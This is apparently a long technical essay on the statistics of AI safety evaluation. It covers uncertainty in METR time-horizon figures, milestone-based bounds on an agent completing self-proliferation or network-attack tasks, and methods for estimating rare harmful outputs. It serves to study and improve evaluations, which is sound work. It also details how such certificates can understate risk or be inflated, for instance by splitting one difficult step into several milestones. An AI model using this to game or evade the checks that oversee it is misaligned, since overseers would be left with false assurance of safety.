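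"At least" is a sensible warning that the true horizon could be much longer, but 16 hours is not a lower bound at 95% confidence, because the interval extends down to 8.5 hours. For someone who needs a figure that the model's horizon very probably exceeds, 8.5 hours is the right one. The 16-hour figure is better treated as the point above which the suite can't be used to distinguish between models.

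### Errors outside the interval

The bootstrap redraws the tasks but always fits the same type of curve to the same human times. Early in 2026, METR found that its software applied a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. In a March note, METR examined how much other choices matter, focusing on Opus 4.6 because it was closest to the end of the suite.

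Better results on short tasks can lower a model's estimated 50% horizon. In one check, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted slope shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% later. Removing those failures made the slope steeper, which lowered the 50% horizon but nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to over 2 hours.

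Here are METR's results for Opus 4.6 under some reasonable alternatives:

| Analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fit | 12 h | about 1 h 10 min |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| Adjusted for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in human times | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

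The shared slope predicted results on unseen task families better than the other curves METR tried. The drop on private tasks came mostly from a few public AI research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thought the scores looked legitimate.

METR found that one person's time on a task can easily be two or three times too long or too short. The tasks with the longest recorded times are likely to be ones whose times came out too long, which inflates the horizons of the best models. To estimate the effect, METR added more random error to the times, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to no error. The method is rough, and METR could not rule out that removing the error would reduce the horizon by anywhere from 0% to 60%.

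METR concluded that reasonable choices generally leave the estimate inside the published interval and that task selection is the biggest source of uncertainty. The first conclusion holds for each choice taken alone, but most of the choices lower the 50% horizon, so their effects add up. When METR combined private tasks with the adjustment for errors, four types of curve gave estimates between 5 h 9 min and 5 h 36 min, close to the interval's lower limit of 5.3 hours. A new interval around those estimates would extend well below that limit.

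*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) also reanalyzes the human times, but finds that taking people's failed attempts into account raises horizons by 28% to 47%. METR leaves out these attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty, but a failed six-hour attempt can also be evidence that the task takes more than six hours. Allowing for random uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by only 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 up or down, about as much as the sampling error for most models.

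Nguyen and Fithian questioned the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. They refitted the results of 26 models with a flexible curve, and in their preferred version they also estimated each task's difficulty from how all the models did on it. Difficulty barely changed across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, and rose almost steadily elsewhere. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore a much smaller improvement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

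Their curves predicted unseen results better than the standard approach on all 12 measures. For the six older models, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the estimates changed substantially, and some moved outside METR's 95% intervals. Those intervals were too narrow, and more attempts could not have fixed them. For the strongest models, which people are most worried about now, the old and new curves nearly coincided.

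Horizons at other success rates depend even more on the choice of curve. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis by Moss that allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. The analysis separates success on a typical task of a given length from average success over all tasks of that length, which changes the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten. METR's formula would put Opus 4.6's 20% horizon at about 120 hours, four times the length of the longest possible task in the suite. An attacker who can try repeatedly may care most about the 20% figure, but it is almost entirely extrapolated. Measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks at each length, by METR's estimate, and almost no scoring errors.

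A developer reporting a time horizon should publish two ranges. The bootstrap interval for Opus 4.6 is 5.3 to 66 hours. The central estimate ranges from about 5 to 12 hours across METR's alternative analyses, or higher if failed human attempts are counted. Merging the two into a single "95%" range would require assigning a probability to each analysis, and nobody has a good basis for doing that.

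### The November 2026 update

METR then built harder tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* to test public models for capabilities that could speed up AI research and development. They also write in the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added more open-ended tasks, and tasks it expects to take humans far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding.

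Horizons measured with the new tasks aren't directly comparable with the 16 hours for Mythos Preview, because new tasks change what the horizon measures. When METR moved from version 1.0 to 1.1, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR attributed the changes mainly to the new tasks and random variation between runs.

METR also tested models on work that a program can't score. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. An interval around a time horizon for tasks that a program can score does not include the uncertainty about this kind of work.

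*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that if the suite were extended with 50 new 32-hour tasks, getting two human times for each would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. A more basic problem, according to Cotra, is that the time one person would need for a month-long software project may not measure how hard it is, because such a project usually consists of smaller pieces that several people could do at once. Nguyen and Fithian add that difficulty could flatten out again among longer tasks, as it did between 2 and 30 minutes, and that a standard fit would not detect this.

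### Why the central number survives

METR's chart has reached far beyond specialists. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople endlessly reposting screenshots of it, often to suggest that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) told its audience that AI was "getting twice as good" about every seven months. The doubling was in the length of task a model can complete, and Nguyen and Fithian's results show that equal multiples of length can represent very different amounts of progress.

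People probably quote the central number because "12 hours" is easier to picture than "somewhere between 5 and 66 hours". A single number also makes it easy to announce a new record. In January 2026 one of the method's main developers wrote for METR that it was impossible to say whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and that it made little sense to care whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the last. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than their separate intervals suggest, because an unusually easy set of tasks raises every model's horizon, but they are still too imprecise to distinguish a 10% lead from a 20% one.

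Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to avoid relying on the central estimate, even for someone who distrusts it. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. After the Opus 4.6 result, Cotra warned against taking the 12-hour estimate literally but raised the forecast to over 100 hours, partly because the model had solved so many of the long tasks.

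Critics also use central estimates. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with OpenAI's and Google's figures for work inside those companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Sampling error is too small to explain these gaps, but a difference in the type of work could. METR's interval applies only to tasks like those in its suite, and METR itself has found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software.

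### A trend through uncertain points

A trend can be estimated much more precisely than the individual points on it. METR's estimate for the first GPT-4, from March 2023, is 3.5 minutes, and its version 1.1 estimate for Opus 4.5, released 32 months later, is 320 minutes. The estimate therefore doubled 6.5 times, or once every 151 days. If the true figure for Opus 4.5 is at the bottom of its interval, the doubling time is 176 days, and if it is at the top, 128 days. The top of the interval is about four times the bottom, but the rate of progress changes by only about 15% either way. Fitting the trend to many models further reduces the effect of any one of them.

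An error that changes all human times by the same factor doesn't affect the trend. If every task takes twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles and the doubling time stays the same. This helps explain why none of ErnestScribbler's variations changed the doubling time by as much as 10%, although some changed the horizons a great deal.

Errors that grow with task length are a bigger problem, and METR has few measured human times for long tasks. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that stronger people attempted the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short, but could not test this without more data from METR. Such errors can distort the estimated doubling time more over shorter periods. Between 2019 and 2025, horizons doubled about 11 times, or once every 196 days. If a bias in the long tasks had created one of those doublings, the corrected doubling time would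 be about 10% longer. At the 89-day rate METR measured for models since 2024, a single year contains only about four doublings, and removing one would lengthen the doubling time by about a third.

The evidence for rapid long-run growth is much stronger than the evidence for how much it has recently sped up. Changing the task suite left the estimated doubling time for 2019–2025 at 196 days but cut the estimate since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR's 95% interval for the 131-day estimate is 107 to 161 days.

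A well-measured trend still doesn't show whether a particular model has crossed a threshold. The top of Opus 4.6's interval is about 12 times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings. At one doubling every 131 days, that is about 16 months of progress, so the trend would not be enough to determine whether a rule that took effect at a 24-hour horizon applied to Opus 4.6.

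## Bounds for tasks that take many steps

If a task has N necessary steps and an agent gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p^N. In an example from *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), an agent is 99% reliable at each step, and its chance of a flawless run falls below one half at 69 steps. On a 32-step task, an agent that is 80% reliable per step would finish about once in 1,300 runs, compared with once in 29 at 90% and almost three times in four at 99%.

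A modest gain in reliability can therefore take a model from never completing a task to usually completing it. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network, the institute's hardest to date. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to break into it, while the two Astra models succeeded in every completed run. If testers count only full successes, the score stays at zero until such a jump.

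The formula is only a rough guide, because agents can recover from mistakes and one mistake can make the next more likely. Also, no one knows whether an agent's risk of failure stays constant through a long task. Zhao proves that the usual time-horizon curve is consistent with both a constant risk and one that rises within each task, provided that tasks of the same length differ enough in difficulty.

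### Multiplying milestone scores

In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to estimate success rates too low to observe directly. The tester divides the task into milestones, which are subtasks the agent has to complete in order. For each milestone, the tester sets up the computer as if the agent had already passed the earlier ones, then runs the agent from there several times. The estimate for the whole task is the product of the results:

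P(task) = P(milestone 1) × P(milestone 2, given 1) × … × P(milestone n, given n − 1)

Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent passes each 1 time in 20, so it completes the task 1 time in 400. A hundred full runs would have a 78% chance of producing no successes, and about 95 of them would end at the first milestone, leaving little evidence about the second. A hundred runs at each milestone would produce about five successes at each, and the variance of the estimate would be less than a ninth as large.

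Phuong and colleagues used the method on self-proliferation tasks, in which an agent might set up its own infrastructure or acquire resources. One task, "Implement paper", had four milestones. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unaided runs at every milestone. From each model's forty failures, the team calculated a 97.5% Bayesian upper limit below 1 in 2,700 on the chance of completing the task in one run. Forty failed runs of the whole task would have given a limit of about 1 in 12.

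Part of that difference comes from the prior. The team gave each milestone a uniform prior, which has an average of one half, so four milestones imply an average success rate of 1 in 16 before any testing. Eight milestones would imply 1 in 256, so an evaluator could lower the estimate just by dividing the task more finely.

### Comparing the product with full runs

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, checked the method on ten tasks that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 could sometimes complete. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and 100 times from each milestone. Each run at a later milestone continued from a randomly chosen run that had passed the previous milestone.

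They first counted a full run as a success only if the agent submitted the right answer at every milestone, in order. On nine of the ten tasks, the success rate then fell within the milestone method's interval. They next counted any run with the right final answer, which is closer to what matters for a dangerous task. The success rate was now above the method's upper limit on seven of the ten. Here are five of the tasks:

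| Task | Milestone estimate | Upper limit | Success rate in full runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a program, run it, edit it again | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3% |
| Solve puzzles leading from folder to folder | 39% | 48% | 79% |
| Calculate quantities of freon | 56% | 65% | 91% |
| Analyze a table of food sales | 77% | 84% | 95% |
| Double a number repeatedly | 95% | 97% | 96% |

Each rate in the last column comes from only 100 runs, so sampling error could explain three of the seven misses, but not the four in the first four rows of the table.

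The method underestimates the agent's chance of success because the product covers only one route to the goal. An agent may complete the milestones in a different order, skip one, guess an intermediate answer or use an approach the tester didn't think of. Højmark and colleagues chose highly sequential tasks, which should have favored the method. They expect larger errors on work such as debugging a large program, where an agent can often fix the faults in any order.

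Network attacks have the same problem. Zero Energy has no planted route, and the Astra models found attack paths its designers had not put there. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a set-up error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A list of milestones written in advance would probably have missed some of these paths.

The prepared starting point can also distort the estimate in either direction. On the program-editing task, only 7 of 100 runs passed the first milestone, and their solutions were poor. Continuing from those solutions gave an estimated success rate of 0.1%, while continuing from a human-written solution gave 4.3%. The success rate in full runs, with every milestone required, was 1%.

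Phuong and colleagues had a fallback method for milestones that a model never passes. The model proposes several next actions, ranked by the probability it assigns to them, and an expert picks the first useful one. Picking the i-th action multiplies the estimated chance of success by 1/(i(i + 1)). Even the top choice halves the estimate, so ten trivial steps cut it by a factor of about 1,000. The method underestimated the success rate on all ten of Højmark and colleagues' tasks. For repeated doubling, it estimated 0.4%, but the model succeeded in 96% of full runs.

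### What a failed attempt erases

Even an accurate product describes only one run, and an attacker can make many. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate the chance that an agent completes a chain of k milestones within a budget of B attempts. Each try at a milestone counts as one attempt, so an agent that passes two milestones and fails the third has used three attempts.

The answer depends on how much progress the agent loses with each failure. It has to start over if defenders notice a failed attack, shut it out and change the passwords, but if nobody is watching, it can keep the passwords it has stolen and try again from the same place. The AI Security Institute's cyber ranges are closer to the second case. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that they lack active defenders and penalties for setting off alerts.

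Suppose every milestone has the same small success probability p. If a failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs k successes in a row. Such a streak has probability p^k and can end at almost any of the B attempts, so the chance of completion is about:

B p^k

If the agent keeps its progress, its k successes can be spread over the whole budget. There are about B^k / k! ways to choose which attempts succeed, so the chance is about:

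(Bp)^k / k!

The first approximation requires B p^k to be small, and the second requires Bp to be small. A checkpoint partway through the task, which saves the progress made so far, gives a result in between. With four milestones, the three rules compare as follows:

| What a failure erases | Chance of completion | Effect of doubling the budget |
|---|---|---|
| All progress | B p⁴ | 2 times the risk |
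| Progress since a checkpoint halfway | B² p⁴ / 2 | 4 times |
| Nothing | B⁴ p⁴ / 24 | 16 times |

Checkpoints also affect how an evaluator should allocate test runs. If p is 1%, an agent needs about 100 attempts to pass a single milestone that has its own checkpoint, but about a million to get through three milestones with no checkpoint between them. With 10,000 attempts, the agent will almost certainly pass the single milestone, so failures there add almost nothing to the bound. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that, when there are many runs and completions are rare, the most efficient test divides nearly all its runs equally among the milestones in the hard stretches.

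### Forty failures, two certificates

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply their method to the "Implement paper" record, which has four milestones with ten failures each. They ask how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

The calculation extends the zero-failure bound from one rate to four. It has to allow for every combination of success rates that would produce forty failures at least 2.5% of the time. The product of the four rates is largest when they are all equal:

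(1 − p)^40 = 0.025, so p = 8.81%

The chance of four successes in a row is then at most 0.0881⁴, or about 1 in 16,600. Phuong and colleagues get 1 in 2,700 because they use a Bayesian limit, which depends on their uniform priors.

If a failure erases all progress, a streak of four successes can end at any of B − 3 attempts in a budget of B attempts. Each has at most a 1 in 16,600 chance of completing a streak, so the total chance is at most 1% for budgets up to 169. This bound counts some possibilities twice, and a computer-assisted proof that avoids the excess raises the budget limit to 185.

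If the agent keeps its progress, it needs any four successes. At 8.81% per attempt, the chance of getting them is 0.8% in 10 attempts and 1.2% in 11, so the certificate covers only 10 attempts. An agent with these success rates that kept its progress for 169 attempts would have a better than 99.9% chance of finishing.

The gap between the two certificates usually widens as the test grows:

| Milestones | Failed runs at each | Attempts covered if progress is lost | Attempts covered if progress is kept |
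|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 4 | 40 | 37,061 | 37 |
| 6 | 10 | 222,455 | 31 |

The difference grows as the agent gets more attempts. For a task with four milestones, certifying that an agent has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding within a million attempts takes about 1,200 failed test runs if each failure erases all progress. If progress is kept, it takes about 16 million, more than any evaluator could run for a task of any length.

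### When multiplying is valid

The proof allows the agent to adapt, remember earlier attempts and get help from a user. It requires these conditions:

- The agent has to pass every milestone in order, with no other route to the goal, and a failure erases everything the chosen rule says it does.
- Every attempt counts toward the budget.
- Whatever has happened so far, the agent's chance of passing the next milestone is no higher than its success rate in the test.

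Højmark and colleagues' results show how easily the first condition fails, and the third is just as hard to meet. An agent that reads an error message and corrects its code is more likely to succeed on its second attempt than on its first, and test runs that all start fresh don't measure that improvement. An evaluator could partly allow for it by giving the agent a record of earlier failures before each test run.

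Multiplying milestone success rates can underestimate the chance of completing a task even when the average success rate in use matches the test. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show this with a task of two milestones in which the agent keeps its progress and has two attempts. Suppose that in 10% of attacks some hidden advantage, such as an unusually careless target, makes every attempt succeed, and that in the other 90% every attempt fails. Tests that draw a new target for each run would find a 10% success rate at each milestone. Multiplying these rates gives a 1% chance of completing the task, but the true chance is 10%. Once the agent has passed the first milestone, it is certain to pass the second, which violates the third condition.

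The same problem could invalidate the certificate for "Implement paper". If 8.81% of attacks had such an advantage, there would still be a 2.5% chance that all forty independent test runs failed. But with only four attempts, the agent would complete the task in 8.81% of attacks instead of 1 in 16,600. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite an earlier software reliability result, by Bishop and Povyakalo, which also implies that testing milestones separately gives no better bound than testing the whole task if successes at different milestones can be related in any way.

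This is a serious objection to certificates with many milestones. In the table, going from four milestones to six multiplies the covered budget by more than 1,300 if progress is lost. An evaluator could get that increase by splitting one difficult step into three parts that nearly always succeed or fail together, even though the agent would be no less dangerous.

### Using a certificate alongside milestone scores

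Milestone scores show where an agent gets stuck, but not always why. On the AI Security Institute's 32-step range, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The institute notes that such a record can't show whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or couldn't sustain a long plan. Starting the model from a prepared state at that step would help separate the two explanations.

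A certificate turns the scores into a limit on the chance of completing the task in a stated number of attempts. To calculate it, the evaluator has to specify how much progress a failure erases, which a list of scores doesn't include. If the evaluator doesn't know, the safe figure to report is the one that assumes progress is kept, because losing progress can only make completion less likely. For "Implement paper", that figure is 10 attempts, fewer than the 40 in the test itself.

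The version used for "Implement paper" certifies nothing if the agent succeeds even once, which limits its use for current models that pass many steps. Evaluators can avoid this problem by treating the easy milestones as certain successes and testing only the hard ones, but they have to choose which milestones to test before seeing the results.

An evaluator who can't rule out other routes to the goal can run the whole task instead. If 40 independent full runs all fail, the 97.5% upper bound on the chance of success in one run under the same conditions is 8.8%, whatever route the agent takes.

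## Estimating failures too rare to observe by ordinary sampling

By the rule of three, if a model completes n runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. A developer who wants to show that a model misbehaves less than once in a million runs therefore needs about three million runs without a failure. Even a model with a true rate of one in three million has a 63% chance of failing at least once in that many runs, and with one failure the developer needs about 4.7 million runs in total to reach the same bound. At $10 a run, roughly the average cost of AISI's longest cyber attempts, three million runs would cost $30 million.

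Estimating such a rate precisely takes even more runs. A standard error of 10% of the rate requires about 100 failures, which takes about 100 million runs when the rate is one in a million. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) note in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that a rate of one in a billion would require about 100 billion runs. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe the same obstacle in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* for ordinary tasks that require 99.999% reliability.

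Rare failures can come from unusual prompts or from unusual answers to an ordinary prompt. The second kind is easy to overlook because testers often sample only one answer per prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on 313 harmful requests, with no attempt to trick them. Llama-3.1-8B complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer, but it complied at least once with 74% of them when 10,000 answers were sampled for each. So for most requests, the elicitation probability (the chance that a sampled answer to a particular prompt shows the behavior) was low but not zero.

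Testers can estimate such probabilities with fewer runs in three main ways. They can sample from a changed distribution and reweight the results, break the rare event into a series of more likely events, or measure failures in a less safe version of the model and use them to estimate the original model's failure rate.

### Reweighting failures from a changed distribution

Importance sampling draws answers from an altered model that fails more often, then gives each failure a weight to correct for the change:

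estimate = (1/N) × sum of f(y) × p(y)/q(y) over the N sampled answers

Here f(y) is 1 if answer y is a failure and 0 otherwise, p(y) is the probability that the original model gives that answer, and q(y) is the probability that the altered model gives it. A tester with access to both models can calculate the weight, p(y)/q(y), exactly by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens under each model and dividing the first product by the second. The estimate is correct on average if the altered model can produce every failure the original can.

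Suppose a model has only two failing answers, A and B, with a combined probability of one in a million. The table shows two altered models that each fail about 20% of the time:

| | Original model | Even alteration | Uneven alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.2 in a million | 4% | 20% |
| Probability of B | 0.8 in a million | 16% | 0.08% |
| Weight of A | | 0.000005 | 0.000001 |
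| Weight of B | | 0.000005 | 0.001 |

With the even alteration, 100 samples contain about 20 failures, and the estimate is 20 × 0.000005 / 100, or one in a million.

With the uneven alteration, 100 samples contain about 20 copies of A and have a 92% chance of containing no B. Without a B, the estimate is about 0.2 in a million, five times too low. In most of the remaining tests, a single B adds 10 in a million and makes the estimate about ten times too high. The average over many tests is correct, but a tester who runs a single test will probably get an underestimate.

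Nothing in the typical sample would warn the tester. All 20 failures have the same weight, and the usual 95% interval runs from 0.12 to 0.28 in a million, which excludes the true rate. Yang and colleagues write the variance of the estimate as:

variance = (μ²/N) × [ (1 − r)/r + χ²/r ]

Here μ is the true failure rate, r is the altered model's failure rate, and χ² measures how much the mix of failures differs between the two models. χ² is zero for the even alteration and about 160 for the uneven one. In the uneven case, the true standard error is 2.8 times the failure rate, but the standard error computed from a sample without B is only 20% of the estimate.

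Testers often check the weights by calculating an effective sample size, which falls as the weights become more uneven. The 20 copies of A in the example would pass this check perfectly. Yang and colleagues explain that a high effective sample size doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate, because the failures with the largest weights may be missing from the sample.

Bootstrap intervals have the same weakness, because resampling the observed outputs can't account for types of output that were never sampled. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) studied how often a model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. They sampled from several distributions tilted toward unusual text, using random edits to move from one completion to another, and combined the results with bootstrap confidence intervals. When Yang and colleagues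 tried the method on events with known probabilities, it estimated moderately rare events accurately but found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

### The first tests on language models

Much of this work starts from a comparison by Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They asked how often a random input makes a model choose a particular token as its next output. The models had only one, two or four layers, and the inputs came from eight simple distributions, such as random hexadecimal characters or English words, with each token drawn independently.

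Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion random inputs through each model for each distribution to find the true rates. They tested the methods on tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use about 65,000 samples, so ordinary sampling would usually have found none of these tokens.

Two of the methods used importance sampling to search for inputs that triggered the token. The first adjusted each position in the input separately, while the second took a random walk through whole inputs, which let it find combinations of tokens that worked together.

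The other two methods extrapolated from the model's activations without searching for inputs that produce the target token. The simpler one fitted a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. The better one, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, split each activation into two parts and paired every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method then counted how many of these would produce the token. The calculation is valid only if the two parts are independent.

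To compare the methods, Wu and Hilton used this loss, where R is the true rate divided by the estimate:

loss = R − ln R − 1

An estimate four times too low and one eleven times too high both have a loss of about 1.5. The average results were:

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same estimate for every token | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell-curve extrapolation | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
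| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, and the random walk had the clearest advantage on the largest model. Many more samples improved Quadratic Logit Decomposition only up to a point, which Wu and Hilton attribute to its false assumption of independence.

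They still saw promise in extrapolation because it doesn't require finding a failure. For example, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen output, so importance sampling would probably give an estimate of zero. But the probability of that output is easy to calculate.

All these methods produce point estimates. The importance-sampling estimates are too low when the search misses triggering inputs, and they were often exactly zero, which makes the loss infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore fitted a correction to each method's results using the true rates. Someone evaluating a real model wouldn't have those rates, so the losses in the table are probably lower than the methods would achieve in practice.

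Later researchers studied whole answers instead of single tokens, natural prompts instead of random strings, and models that sample their answers instead of always choosing the likeliest token. They also tried to score estimates of zero without first using the true rates to correct them.

### Splitting a rare event into likelier ones

Splitting methods multiply conditional probabilities, much as the milestone method does, but they use levels of a score instead of steps in a task. If the score measures how close an answer is to a failure, and L₁ to L_K are rising thresholds with failure at L_K, then:

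P(failure) = P(score ≥ L₁) × P(score ≥ L₂, given ≥ L₁) × … × P(score ≥ L_K, given ≥ L_K−1)

Every answer above the last threshold is also above the earlier ones, so this product includes every route to failure, while the milestone product can leave some out.

A tester might start with 1,000 samples and keep the 100 with the highest scores, using the lowest score kept as a threshold. The tester copies these until there are 1,000 again, then randomly changes the copies, rejecting any change that takes a copy below the threshold. The changes must also keep the copies distributed like the original model's answers above that threshold. After six rounds, each keeping one sample in ten, the estimated probability of reaching the final threshold is one in a million. If the samples in each round were independent, the 6,000 samples would give a standard error of about 23% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling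 would need more than 18 million runs to match that. The actual saving is smaller because changing the copies takes extra computation and copies of the same answer remain correlated.

The estimate will be too low if the score is misleading in the early rounds. One type of failure may develop only from answers that score poorly at first, and the method will discard those answers before they can become failures.

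In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (July 2026), Parulekar and Liu applied splitting to Wu and Hilton's test problems. They searched among activations instead of inputs and scored each one by the target token's margin over its strongest competitor. Since an arbitrary activation might never occur in the model, they fitted a heavy-tailed distribution to real activations and sampled from that. The resulting estimate applies to the fitted distribution, and it is too low when that distribution has too little probability in its tails, as happened for some tokens with hexadecimal inputs.

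They also proposed a new loss for comparing estimates:

loss = ∫ (t − true rate) / (t + ε)^α dt, with the integral running from the true rate to the estimate

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero, and a higher α penalizes underestimates more heavily. When α is about 1.5, an estimate ten times too low incurs a similar penalty to one ten times too high. The loss is a proper scoring rule, so reporting one's best estimate minimizes the expected penalty. When averaging over tokens, Parulekar and Liu also reweight the losses so that the more common events don't dominate.

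The best method depended on α. With roughly equal penalties, splitting beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized more heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did best because it usually overestimated the rate. A safety evaluator might reasonably prefer it for that reason, but this tendency was seen on only three small models, and it doesn't make the estimate an upper bound.

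Splitting doesn't always need access to a model's internals. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies it to pairs of prompts and responses at rising levels of severity. This produces both an estimate and examples of increasingly severe behavior that people can inspect.

The measure of progress can greatly affect the result. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) compares many versions of a related method on an event that direct sampling estimates at 9.1 in 100,000. Ten of these versions gave estimates from 5.0 to 12.4 in 100,000, and eight were below the direct figure. One gave 8.0 with a spread of 1.3 either way, and another gave 11.3 with a spread of 23.

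Other methods score an answer while the model is still writing it. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) train a function to predict from a partial answer how well the finished one will match a target. They then concentrate computation on the promising partial answers. *Adaptive multilevel twisted sequential Monte Carlo for rare events estimation in language models*, an August 2026 preprint cited in *PosteriorBench* (2026), combines this approach with multiple levels.

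Zhao and colleagues can also calculate lower and upper bounds on the logarithm of the quantity they estimate, such as a failure probability. These bounds hold on average over repeated runs, not at a stated confidence for one run. The upper bound also requires genuine samples of the failure. According to Yang and colleagues, training the prediction function on a pass-or-fail event requires examples of the failure too, and finding them may be as hard as finding the failure in the first place.

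### Working back from a less safe version

Safety training often makes harmful answers rare without removing them, so a less safe version of the same model can be a good source of failures. Angell and colleagues use such a version for importance sampling. To keep the importance weights from varying too much, they adjust how strongly the less safe version differs from the original, and may let the original finish an answer that the less safe version began.

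For each request, they compared an estimate from 1,000 altered samples with one from 10,000 ordinary samples, and most pairs agreed. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of about one in 10,000. With 500 ordinary samples, a tester would have a 5% chance of seeing at least one such failure.

The evidence that the estimates are accurate also stops at about the same rate. One failure in 10,000 ordinary runs gives a 95% interval for the failure rate of about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800, and Angell and colleagues excluded requests with no failures in those runs from the comparison. Some of their estimates are far lower, such as 5 in a trillion for one request to the model Phi-4, which no ordinary test could check. Rewording that request raised the estimate to 1.5 in 1,000. A very low rate for one prompt is therefore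 little evidence about the rates for similar prompts, although extreme-value methods can use many such estimates to forecast failures on new prompts.

The method produces a point estimate for each prompt. This estimate will usually be too low if the original model fails in ways the altered one rarely does, or if the judge misses harmful answers. False alarms raise the estimate and, as in ordinary tests, matter most when failures are rare.

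Yang and colleagues go further by training the altered model specifically for importance sampling. The training rewards signs that the model is moving toward the failure and penalizes it for departing too far from the original model. The training doesn't need examples of the failure.

They tested this on 319 events in two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. Most events were the appearance of a particular word in up to 50 tokens of text, which let them calculate reliable reference rates down to one in a billion. The table shows how many samples they needed for 95% of repeated estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true rate. The last column also counts training the altered model.

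| Event in GPT-2 Small's text | True rate | Ordinary samples | Altered samples | Computing cost compared with ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word in 50 tokens (average of ten words) | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 times cheaper |
| Three words in order | 1 in 800,000 | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times cheaper |
| Three words in any order | 1 in 270,000 | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times cheaper |
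| Three very common words in order | 1 in 390 | 1,156 | 96 | 59 times more expensive |

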